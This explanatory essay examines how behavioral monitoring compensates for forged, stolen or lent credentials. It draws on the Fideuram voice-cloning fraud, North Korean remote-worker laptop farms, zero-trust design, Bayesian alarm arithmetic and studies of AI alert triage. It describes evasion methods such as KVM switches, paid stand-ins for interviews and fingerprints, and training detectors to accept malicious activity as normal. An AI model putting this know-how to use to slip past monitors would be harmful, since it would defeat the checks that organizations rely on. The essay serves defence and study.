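# Trusting behavioral monitoring when credentials and appearances can be forged

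## What credentials and appearances prove, and how they fail

Behavioral monitoring means repeatedly judging a party by its recorded actions after it has gained access to an account, a workplace or a computer system. Banks monitor payments, employers monitor staff who handle sensitive data, and AI developers monitor programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Monitoring supplements an older method, in which a gatekeeper decides once, before granting access, based on what the newcomer presents.

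Newcomers present credentials and appearances. A credential is something a party offers to prove identity or permission, such as a password, a passport, a signed digital key or a test certificate. An appearance is a face, a voice, a manner or a self-description that observers take as a sign of who or what someone is. Impostors have always exploited both, and the main recent change is that doing so has become cheaper. Cheap software can copy a voice from a short recording, lay one face over another during a video call and produce a passable picture of a driver's license, and criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk. How far a record of conduct can make up for this depends on what credentials and appearances proved before, which was less than people tend to assume.

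### The Fideuram transfers

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The sender asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then phoned and confirmed the instruction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the callers had used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. Molesini told his finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million left the bank.

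Molesini knew the lawyer, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026), which retells reporting by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. This makes the case more troubling than a stranger's bluff, because people ordinarily treat recognizing a known voice as good evidence, and here that recognition helped the thieves. The finance department's order came from Molesini, the real chairman, who had the authority to give it, so checking his identity or authority would not have exposed the fraud.

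Fideuram noticed irregularities in the transfers soon afterwards and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Chinese institutions blocked more than €40 million, and a seizure order in May froze another €13 million at a bank in Portugal. Reuters reports that about €36 million is still missing after passing through a chain of accounts and into cryptocurrency. These sums do not quite add up, since €95 million less €53 million leaves €42 million. Both banks declined to comment. Milan prosecutors have one foreign suspect on their register, though Sky TG24 notes that the name may belong to an invented identity.

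Neither outlet explains which irregularities raised the alarm, so the case is weak evidence for any particular kind of monitoring. The message and the voice were both accepted as genuine before the movement of the money revealed the fraud. In an earlier Italian case, in 2025, fraudsters mimicked a government minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, which he later got back.

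### Three questions behind a check

A gatekeeper may want to know whether a party is the same one as before, whether it is allowed to take a given action, and whether it will act well.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover credentials at length. Federal agencies follow the guidelines, and many companies borrow from them. They separate identity proofing, in which a service links a new applicant to a real person, from authentication, in which a returning user shows control of the password, device or key on record. A successful login gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the person who came last time. The service decides separately whether that visitor may open a given file or send a given payment, by checking the account's permissions. Neither identity proofing nor authentication predicts what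 the visitor will do next.

Some credentials do bear on how someone will behave, such as a security clearance, a professional license, a reference from a former employer or a credit record. Developers use test results in much the same way for AI models. Each of these summarizes conduct that somebody else observed up to the day of issue, so it shares the main weakness of behavioral evidence, which is that a party can change or may have had an ulterior motive for behaving well.

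Za's *What do we know about the data breach at Intesa Sanpaolo?* reports that prosecutors in Bari have investigated an allegation that an Intesa employee at a branch in the small town of Bitonto looked into the current accounts of around 3,500 customers, possibly including Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni. If the allegation is right, the person viewing the accounts was a real employee whom the bank had correctly identified, so a stronger login would not have prevented it.

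The Justice Department's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (2025) describes a sharper example, a Georgia indictment in which prosecutors allege that four North Koreans took jobs at virtual-currency businesses to earn their employers' trust, then stole assets worth more than $750,000. They lied about who they were, but an employer who looked only at their work would have seen satisfactory staff until the day of the theft.

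### How a credential fails

Forging a credential means making a fake one or altering a real one. The result has a flaw somewhere, which a good enough examiner may find. Examining a stolen credential won't reveal the theft, because the credential is genuine and the only problem is who is using it. A thief who copies a password leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months.

Some people willingly lend their credentials to impostors. According to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States issued with ten allied nations, North Korean workers seeking jobs on freelance platforms use images of identity documents from helpers in third countries, then do the work themselves. Others pay Americans for the use of their names. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, mentions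 an active-duty US soldier who was convicted and sentenced for letting the workers use his identity. A lent credential is harder to catch than a stolen one because the owner will vouch for it if a suspicious employer calls.

Identity checks don't show whether someone is acting freely. A bank customer who makes a transfer under threat passes every check because they are who the bank thinks they are. Threats can also target the people who grant access. In an October 2026 notice that Greig quotes, the FBI reported that paid helpers had made in-person threats against companies that removed accounts linked to the North Korean workers. As Molesini found, deception has much the same result as a threat, because an authorized person uses their authority for someone else's purpose.

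The issuer can also fail. A company that hires an impostor gives that person a real account, laptop and badge, so the credentials are technically authentic. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen et al., 2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, classes such workers as insider threats for this reason, although they were never legitimate insiders.

### Credentials that resist forgery

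Some kinds of credentials have become easy to fake, but others mostly have not. A password is weak because its owner has to reveal it to use it, so a convincing copy of a login page can collect it. A photographed document is weak because the employer or bank that receives the upload can examine only an image, not the paper, hologram or chip. Faces and voices were never secret, and NIST's guidelines accept a face or fingerprint for login only together with a physical device that the person holds.

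With a hardware key, a chip in a phone, laptop or small USB device generates two mathematically linked numbers when a user registers. The service stores one, the public key, and the other, the private key, stays in the chip. At each login the service sends a new random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the service uses the public key to confirm that only that chip could have made the signature. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded exchange because the next login will use a different number. Web browsers also add the site's address to the data the chip signs, so a signature that a victim makes on a fake bank page won't work at the real bank. For its highest level of assurance, NIST requires a private key that nobody can export from the device. One level down, a service must offer at least one login method that resists fake pages in this way.

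The same mathematics can protect documents. A state that issues a modern passport signs the data in its chip, so changing the photograph or even one letter of the name there invalidates the signature. A 2024 European Union regulation extends the idea to everyday use by requiring each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds signed credentials and lets the holder show only what a transaction needs, such as proof of being over 18 without the date of birth. Engineers are applying similar signatures to requests from AI agents.

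A determined issuer can make credentials very hard to forge and hard to copy, but other failures remain. Malicious software on an unlocked computer can issue commands as the user or copy the session token, a small piece of data that a browser uses to show that its user has already logged in. The chip signs for whoever has the device and its PIN, including a friend, a tenant or a paid accomplice. If a help desk replaces lost keys for callers who sound right, an attacker can get one by impersonating the user over the phone.

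Fideuram's loss also shows how people can bypass a strong credential. Nobody needed to break a key, because the request reached Molesini through a consumer messaging app. A rule that executives act only on instructions signed with a known key would probably have prevented the loss. Executives would have to follow that rule even when they receive an urgent message from the boss.

### The North Korean remote workers

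United States court records describe a fraud in which credentials are forged, stolen, lent and issued by mistake. Sanctions largely cut North Korea off from foreign trade and finance, and its government has responded in part by placing thousands of skilled programmers in remote jobs under false names. Welling and colleagues cite an estimate that the scheme earns $800 million a year. Most of these workers do the work they were hired to do, and their salaries go to the state and its weapons programs.

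In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced two New Jersey men for running the US side of one such operation. Kejia Wang, 42, received 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang, 39, received 92 months. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, many of them in the Fortune 500, between about 2021 and October 2024. The scheme brought in more than $5 million for North Korea and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. The American helpers earned nearly $700,000 between them.

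The Justice Department's charging document, *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*, gives the clearest account of how the group got past hiring departments. In May 2021 a conspirator opened an account with a commercial background-check service of the sort employers use. Over about the next two years, the group used that account to run searches on more than 700 Americans. Prosecutors list 39 of those people whose identities the group later used. In 2023 the group ran more searches through a second service. The conspirators then looked for suitable remote jobs, including some at defense contractors with security clearance, and wrote résumés and online profiles to match. They forged passports, driver's licenses and Social Security cards that combined a real American's name and number with the overseas worker's photograph.

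This explains why the background checks passed. A background check compares the details on an application with the public record, and these details were accurate. They belonged to somebody with an address history, a valid Social Security number and presumably no criminal past. The check could not establish any connection between that record and the applicant. The only link was the photograph on the forged license, which matched the face in the interview because the forgers had put that face on the license.

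A background check is informative to the extent that honest applicants and impostors pass it at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of honest applicants pass and only 20 percent of impostors do. Passing then multiplies the odds that an applicant is honest by 95/20, or 4.75, which is called the likelihood ratio. If impostors run every name through the same kind of service in advance and discard those with adverse findings, they will also pass at least 95 percent of the time. The ratio then drops to 1 or slightly below, and a clear result is no longer evidence that an applicant is honest.

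In December 2022, an overseas worker used the identity of "Thomas H.", a real US citizen, to apply to a California software company that prosecutors call Company A. He sent in a fake California license and Social Security card, and the company hired him as a full-time software engineer on January 17, 2023. That month he signed, under penalty of perjury, the federal form certifying that he was eligible to work. He also gave the payroll department details of a US bank account, which fed a money-transfer account in the name of a woman in Taiwan. In cases like this, the employer also passes the false details to the government, so the tax and Social Security agencies record wages for people who never earned them.

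The laptop could still reveal where the workers were. Companies expect a remote employee's machine to connect from roughly where the employee claims to live, and a login from northeastern China would stand out. The workers therefore asked employers to ship the computers to American homes. Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers who together hosted hundreds of company machines, an arrangement that investigators call a laptop farm. The helpers logged in with details the workers sent them, then either installed remote-desktop software or attached a KVM switch, a box that relays keyboard, video and mouse signals over the internet. A KVM switch leaves far fewer traces for a security team to find than remote-desktop software does, because the laptop registers it as an ordinary keyboard and screen.

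The laptop farm is also the best available test of the hardware-held key, which would not have stopped the scheme. If a company had put an unexportable key in each of those laptops, the chip would have correctly signed every login from a house in New Jersey, even though the user was in Dandong. A digital identity wallet would have worked better at the hiring stage, since a forged license with a substituted photograph would fail the signature check. But it would push the organizers toward people willing to present their own genuine wallets for a fee, and they already pay such people.

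The damage included stolen data as well as misdirected wages. From January to April 2024, one overseas worker accessed a laptop and files belonging to a California defense contractor that builds AI-powered equipment, and took technical data controlled under US arms-export rules.

### What exposed the workers

*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) is the security-training company KnowBe4's own account of hiring a principal software engineer in 2024. In four video interviews, staff confirmed that the candidate matched the photograph on the application, which was a stock picture altered with AI. References and a background check came back clear. The company shipped him a Mac, and at 9:55 on the evening of July 15 the company's security software began to raise alerts that someone was altering session history files, moving suspicious files and running unauthorized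 programs. When the security team contacted the new hire, he said he was following a guide to fix a slow router. He could not take a call, and then he stopped answering. At about 10:20 the team cut the machine off.

Twenty-five minutes of the worker's conduct revealed what weeks of vetting had missed. But the case makes monitoring look more effective than it is, because the worker did something crude on arrival. A colleague of his who only wrote code would have set off none of those alerts. Sjouwerman also concedes that the paperwork contained some earlier signs, such as inconsistent names in the background check. He lists a laptop delivery address away from the employee's claimed home as a warning sign for others.

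A staffing agency supplied Amazon with a contractor who apparently lived in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, heise's account of a Bloomberg interview with Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, reports that software on the laptop showed keystrokes taking about 110 milliseconds to reach the company's servers, instead of the usual few dozen. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so 10,000 kilometers of extra cable adds about 50 milliseconds in each direction, not counting delays from equipment. Amazon watched the contractor for a few days, obtained his job application, found patterns it knew from other North Korean cases and dismissed him.

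The delay was good evidence because the worker could not easily remove it. Borrowing an American address would not shorten the distance his keystrokes had to travel. But slow keystrokes can also have innocent causes, such as a satellite connection or an overloaded home network, and the delay seems to have started the inquiry more than settled it. Schmidt acknowledged that Amazon found the man only because it was looking for North Korean workers.

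The Arizona address belonged to a woman whose laptop farm had served workers at more than 300 US companies. She was sentenced to eight and a half years. When agents raided the house in 2023, they found 90 laptops and a system for tracking which laptop went with which worker (Gerut, 2025, *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*). It seems unlikely that all of the companies that hired these workers were careless.

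The multi-country alert of July 2026 gives a longer list of signs. Some concern paperwork, such as several accounts that use one identity document, or an account holder whose name differs from the name on the payment account. Others appear only after work begins. For these, the FBI and its partners tell platforms to look for many accounts on one internet address, one account that changes addresses within a short time, unusually long sessions, and total working hours too high for one person. Clients may also notice that they deal with different people at different times of day, because the workers often run an account as a team.

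These signs all have ordinary explanations. Housemates share an internet connection, travelers change addresses, and some freelancers work extreme hours. The governments behind the alert treat a combination of signs as grounds for suspicion, but they give no figures for how often honest freelancers show the same combination. Without those figures, an employer cannot know how many innocent people the list would flag.

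### The other side adapts

Advice about credentials goes out of date quickly. In July 2025 the FBI (2025) told employers to ask video candidates to wave a hand in front of their faces, which may disrupt AI-generated video, and to point the camera out of a window and answer questions about the place. It also recommended requiring drug tests or fingerprinting in person where possible, which a candidate living overseas could not easily do. By October 2026, in the notice that Greig quotes, the bureau was reporting that North Koreans pay Americans to appear on camera, sit through interviews, submit fingerprints and complete urine tests. The fingerprints are real, but they belong to someone who never does the job.

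The same notice describes North Koreans who win jobs at Western companies and then outsource the work itself to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. If one freelancer does all the typing from the first day, monitoring for departures from normal behavior won't detect the substitution, because the employer's record of normal behavior is based on the freelancer.

Employers in the United States cannot respond to forged credentials by demanding more documents. Welling and colleagues explain that immigration law requires an employer to accept documents that look valid on their face, and forbids it to ask for more than the eligibility form requires or to reverify workers without cause. Civil-rights law forbids scrutinizing applicants more closely because of an accent or a surname. They recommend screening everyone in similar roles identically, using objective indicators.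 Their examples are largely behavioral: unexplained location anomalies, odd requests about where to ship a device, and unauthorized remote-access tools. These legal limits add to the technical reasons for monitoring behavior.

Welling and colleagues warn that a dismissed worker may apply again under a new name, now with inside knowledge of the company's systems and of what its recruiters want to hear. A login system is of little use against someone who wants to look new, because it recognizes returning users well only when they want to be recognized. Welling and colleagues suggest comparing delivery addresses, bank details and portfolio material with those from earlier incidents, to find habits that persist when the name changes.

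The size of the problem is uncertain. Welling and colleagues, citing threat-intelligence groups, report that the number of companies infiltrated rose 220 percent in a year. Many such groups sell protection, and they can count only the cases that are discovered, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. Schmidt's remark about Amazon's contractor also suggests this. The law-enforcement numbers are firmer, but they measure police activity. Greig reports that in one week of September 2026, federal agents targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

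### From one check to many

Security engineers had the idea of repeated checking before the current wave of impersonation. Older corporate networks checked people when they entered but not as they moved around inside, so anyone who got in with a stolen password or a job offer could move freely. NIST described the alternative in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). Despite its name, the system does trust users and machines, in small amounts and for short periods, but it doesn't assume they deserve access because they are already inside the network.

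In practice, each request for a file or an application goes to a decision point, where software considers who is asking, which device they are using, whether that device is up to date, how sensitive the resource is and, if the organization records past behavior, whether the request fits the user's pattern. Approval covers only that resource for that session, and an administrator can end the session early if something changes.

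Repeating a check adds little against a lent credential. A machine in a laptop farm is a real company device, correctly configured, on an American home connection, with the right account logged in. It would pass the same test every hour, because the accomplice has supplied all the evidence the test uses. Later checks help only if they use evidence the accomplice cannot supply, such as the delay between keystrokes in the Amazon case.

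Narrow permissions, the other half of zero trust, help even when every check fails. KnowBe4 restricted its new hires to an area without access to production systems. The impostor it hired had a valid account, a company laptop and 25 minutes to act, but according to Sjouwerman, the impostor took nothing.

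## How monitoring turns behavior into an alarm

The alerts that exposed KnowBe4's new hire came from a process that is much the same in banks, offices and systems of AI agents. At enrollment, an organization opens an account and records whose it is. Software then logs the account's activity, such as logins, file openings and payments. Raw logs are too long and uneven to compare directly, so engineers choose features, numbers that summarize the log, like files opened per day or the share of logins from new devices. The baseline is the values of those features over some earlier period. For each new hour or day, software compares the features with the baseline to calculate an anomaly score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A reviewer, usually a person, investigates, and the organization then drops the matter, asks for an explanation or cuts off access.

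Suppose an accounts clerk opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much her daily count varies) of 10. If she opens 90 files one day, she is five standard deviations above her average, which would trigger an alarm set at four. This score measures only how unusual the day was, so a reviewer has to find out whether she was, say, copying files to sell or preparing for an audit.

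Real detectors combine many features. Beadles and Cain (2026) used synthetic logs for 2,000 normal employees and 99 malicious ones in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*. They cut each employee's record into windows of 12 to 96 hours, and counted logins, emails, file accesses and other actions in each hour or two of the window. They trained a neural network to compress and rebuild windows from periods without an attack. Such a network rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score.

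Most of those hourly counts are zero, so a network can achieve a low average error just by predicting inactivity. Beadles and Cain therefore scored whether anything happened separately from how much happened. For short attacks, nearly all the useful information came from whether anything happened at an odd time. The amount of activity helped only with longer campaigns. So even before anyone sets a threshold, the choice of features and window length determines which kinds of misconduct a detector can find.

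Beadles and Cain knew when each attack took place, so they could leave it, and a week on either side, out of the training data for the baseline. A company setting up monitoring doesn't have this knowledge, so it has to assume that its staff are behaving normally at the time.

### What to compare behavior with

Comparing a party's behavior with its own past works best against a stolen account, because a thief rarely uses an account the way its owner did. It also suits people with unusual jobs, since their unusual behavior becomes part of their baseline. But people's habits also drift for innocent reasons, so the software has to keep updating the baseline, and a patient wrongdoer can change slowly enough that the misconduct becomes part of it.

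Monitoring can compare a party with its peers without needing a record of that party's past behavior. A company might compare the clerk with other accounts staff and flag anyone who opens far more files than the rest. This can catch someone who has behaved badly since the first day, but it also flags an employee whose job is legitimately different. It fails if the whole group has the same bad habit.

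The remaining approach is to search the logs for known bad patterns, called signatures, which requires no baseline. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes signatures as quick and efficient against known attacks but poor at finding new ones. Anomaly detection, his term for flagging whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, could catch new attacks and the abuse of legitimate access, but he warns that attackers may train such a system to classify their activity as normal.

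In the previous section's cases, monitoring relied on signatures and comparisons with peers. KnowBe4's new hire had no history at the company to compare against, and the alerts were for actions that are suspicious from anybody, such as running unauthorized programs. Amazon's contractor stood out because his keystrokes took longer to arrive than other people's. They had probably been slow since he started, so comparing them with his own past keystrokes would not have revealed anything unusual.

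### From an alarm to a probability

An alarm should raise a reviewer's suspicion by a definite amount. The rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that a party is bad are the odds before the alarm, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio for an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate.

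The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph records bodily reactions such as heart rate during questioning rather than a person's work, but the same arithmetic applies to any alarm. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research on polygraphs supports. If the threshold is low enough to catch 80 percent of spies, 8 of the 10 fail the test, and so do 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, a false alarm rate of 16 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 5, meaning that a spy is about five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. Before the test, the odds that any given employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1:999. A failed test raises them to about 1:200, so an employee who fails is still almost certainly loyal.

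Raising the threshold makes it more likely that a flagged person is a spy, but it also lets more spies through. The table below compares both of the council's versions with a rule that flags nobody. Precision is the share of flagged people who are spies, and accuracy is the share of all 10,000 people whom the test classifies correctly.

| Threshold | Spies caught (of 10) | Loyal staff flagged (of 9,990) | Likelihood ratio | Precision | Accuracy |
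|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 1,598 | 5 | 0.5% | 84% |
| High | 2 | 39 | 51 | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | none | none | 99.9% |

The council concluded that if agencies use polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Medical screening similarly follows a cheap first test with a better one, but the council found no better second test for spies.

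Suppose half of all spies and 1 percent of loyal employees had bank deposits they couldn't explain. These invented rates give a likelihood ratio of 50. Assume also that the deposits are independent of the polygraph, meaning that within each group, people who fail it are no more likely to have such deposits than people who pass. For someone who fails the polygraph and has unexplained deposits, the odds of being a spy are then about 1:4, up from 1:200 with the polygraph alone. Four spies and 16 loyal employees would show both signs. Investigators could work through those 20 people, but they would miss the other six spies. If the agency flagged everyone who showed either sign, it would catch 9 of the 10 spies and flag about 1,680 loyal employees.

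Signs are often not independent. An employee going through a divorce might be anxious during a polygraph and also be moving money around. In the extreme case, all of the roughly 100 loyal employees with unexplained deposits would have failed the polygraph too. The group with both signs would then contain 4 spies and 100 loyal employees, so the odds would be 1:25, and the second sign would have multiplied the odds by 8 instead of 50. A second examiner who read the same charts and always agreed with the first would leave the odds unchanged at 1:200. In an appendix on combining tests, the National Research Council warns that any dependence between them reduces the new information each one adds.

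Behavioral monitoring is especially prone to this mistake because one innocent change can affect many features. An employee who moves to the night shift logs in at new hours, perhaps from home, and may open different files. Software that treats these as three independent signs and multiplies their ratios counts one change three times.

### When wrongdoing is very rare

Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to computer networks. He imagined a small office whose machines produce a million log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are break-ins. A detector that catches both break-ins and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the detector produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms are real.

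The detection rate matters much less than the false alarm rate. If the better detector caught only 70 percent of break-ins, the share of its alarms that were real would fall from 66 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the main limit on intrusion detection. The anomaly detectors in the evaluations he reviewed had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude above his requirement. Some signature-based systems came close to meeting it in tests, though he doubted the results would carry over to real networks.

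Axelsson estimated his base rates, and he conceded that the example suits some threats better than others. An impostor who uses an account for weeks leaves far more than one suspicious event, which gives a detector more evidence. But later measurements support the general picture. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a study of one security operations center, the office where a company's analysts review alerts. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent of them were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49 percent were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

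This problem does not show up in accuracy figures. In the polygraph example, a rule that flags nobody is the most accurate of the three. Researchers also often test detectors on data in which attacks are far more common than in practice. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) includes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed 100 alerts, half of them real, and judged 98 correctly. It dismissed all 50 false alerts, but 50 is too few to measure a low false alarm rate. A reviewer that wrongly escalated 6 percent of false alerts would still dismiss all 50 about one time in twenty. At 24,000 alerts a day, it would send people more than 1,400 false ones.

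A common alternative to accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is a fair measure of how well a detector ranks cases, but it doesn't depend on the base rate. A detector can have the same AUC where half of all cases are bad and where one in 10,000 is, even though its precision is far lower in the second setting.

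On one type of short attack, Beadles and Cain's detector had an AUC of 0.98, but the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly its average precision across thresholds, was only 0.23. When they trained and tested it on short attacks alone, the AUC rose to above 0.99 and the average precision to 0.81. An analyst would notice a great difference between the two versions despite their similar AUCs. Both probably scored better than they would in use, because the researchers tuned the scoring weights on the test data.

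### How many alarms people can read

The choice of threshold depends largely on how many alarms people have time to investigate. If each alert took five minutes, 24,000 alerts would occupy 250 analysts for an eight-hour day. Analysts also stop paying attention when most alarms are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

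One remedy is to silence the alerts that waste the most time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of this practice in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many companies and security products use. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern in a log. One raises an alert when somebody deletes important scheduled tasks in Windows. Microsoft's antivirus program removes and recreates its own tasks during upgrades, so every upgrade caused a false alarm. In December 2022 a maintainer made a reasonable fix by adding an exclusion, with no expiry date, for accounts that belong to machines instead of people.

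Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program that compared successive versions of each rule, 8,234 revisions in all. The program counted a revision as a suppression if the revision added exclusions without widening the rule's coverage. A hand check of 120 revisions confirmed 83 percent of the suppressions the program had identified. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 87 percent of exclusions were still in force three years later.

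Exclusions probably last because people review a rule when it causes trouble, and an exclusion stops the trouble. They lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique, but that group had only 71 exclusions, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The lost coverage matters because an intruder could meet the conditions of many exclusions without special privileges. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to complaints from many organizations, so a company that tunes rules for its own network may clean up exclusions more or less often than they do.

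Another remedy is to keep every alert and sort them so that analysts read the most suspicious first. Many companies do this with risk-based alerting, which scores an alert partly by what else is happening on the same machine or account. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, broke the method down into five assumptions. An alert is riskier if:

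- its rule has a high severity level
- many alerts arrive close together
- several different kinds of alert arrive close together
- its kind is rare
- it doesn't recur on a regular schedule

The researchers tested these assumptions on eight sets of alerts, one from a real company's network with a simulated attack added. For each set, they combined the five scores using weights taken from the other seven sets. The combination had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone. The best single sign was a mix of different alerts within an hour, with an AUC of 0.87.

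Rarity and irregular timing did no better than chance. This is a problem for anomaly detection, which assumes that unusual behavior is suspicious. The test data may partly explain the result, because in one set 98 percent of the alerts came from the attack, which made innocent alerts the rare ones.

In the set where real alerts were rarest, 44 out of 9,186, an analyst who read only the top tenth would find 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts were sorted by severity. The analyst would still have to read about 919 alerts, 95 percent of them false. The best version also uses alerts that arrive after the one it is scoring, so it can't rank an alert immediately. When it used only earlier alerts, its average AUC fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. Uetz and colleagues call that drawback manageable, which seems optimistic for an organization that needs to stop an attack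 in progress.

Companies have also begun to let language models do the first review of alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which a model closed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but also between a third and a half of the alerts where the evidence it was given showed an attack. The model entirely removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had caught from the analysts' queue.

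Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found a reason for such errors. They gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network and let them search the logs for evidence. Five common ways of organizing the agents' work each missed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. When a search found nothing, the agents tended to treat that as evidence that the alert was harmless, though they might have run the wrong search. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to people.

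About 18 percent of the alerts in that test came from attacks, so nearly everything the system escalated was a real attack. It wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same rate, a center with 24,000 alerts a day would get about 280 false escalations alongside its roughly two real attacks. The test was also narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests.

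The standard for a correct decision changes too. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) revised an AI reviewer's instructions until it missed no real threats among 100 past alerts of each of four types from a large company's operations center, then tried it on 150 later ones. It still caught every threat in three types, though one of these may have had as few as five, and about 81 percent in the fourth. Such declines happen partly because an internet address that analysts had to escalate last month becomes harmless once the company blocks it. Chen and colleagues recommend regularly checking a sample of the alerts the AI has closed, and rewriting its instructions from recent cases when its performance starts to decline.

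### Whose record it is

Behavioral monitoring assumes that the actions in a record belong to the person named on it. If an impostor enrolls under a false name, that assumption is wrong from the first day, and the baseline describes the impostor's behavior. For example, an overseas worker used the identity of Thomas H. to get a job in California. If the real Thomas H. had then used the company laptop, his behavior would have looked anomalous.

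More data doesn't correct this error. A year of consistent behavior shows that one person, or one well-organized team, has been using the account, but that consistency is about equally likely whether or not the user is Thomas H. (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Peer comparison and signatures can still help because they don't rely on the false baseline. Otherwise the employer has to check the enrollment itself, for instance by meeting the new hire in person.

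A party can also abandon a bad record and start again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this problem for online communities, where creating a new name may take only a few keystrokes. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up each name's history.

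If names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. A cheater then gains 1 point now but loses at least that much later, provided that players expect to stay long enough. If players can change names freely, a cheater can take a new name after each offense and be welcomed as a newcomer.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues," which means cooperating while established players cheat them. A player who cheats and changes names gains 1 point, then loses 1 in the next round instead of gaining 1, so cheating leaves anyone likely to stay worse off. Honest newcomers lose points too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does substantially better. Treating newcomers well and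 punishing everybody after a single offense would work in theory, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation.

In one reported case, an online support group for parents of premature babies discovered an impostor among its about 400 members. Some parents stopped posting, the group began verifying people, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers. Employers also burden newcomers when they put new hires on probation or, like KnowBe4, keep them away from important systems. This limits what a dismissed impostor can gain by applying again under another name.

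Entry fees can also make new names costly, but they keep out honest people who can't afford them. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community and that doesn't reveal who the person is. Members could then build up a record that they could not discard. Somebody still has to check credentials at enrollment to make sure that nobody gets two identifiers, and a member can still lend an identifier to someone else.

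## Recognizing a person, and telling people from programs

A stranger can use a lent password or key as well as its owner can, but the owner's way of typing is harder to lend. People hold down keys for different lengths of time and pause differently between particular letters, mostly without noticing. Recognizing people by such habits is called behavioral biometrics. It checks only whether the person now using an account is the one who enrolled. Websites also have to work out whether a visitor is a person at all, because language models can now operate a browser.

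### From keystrokes to a template

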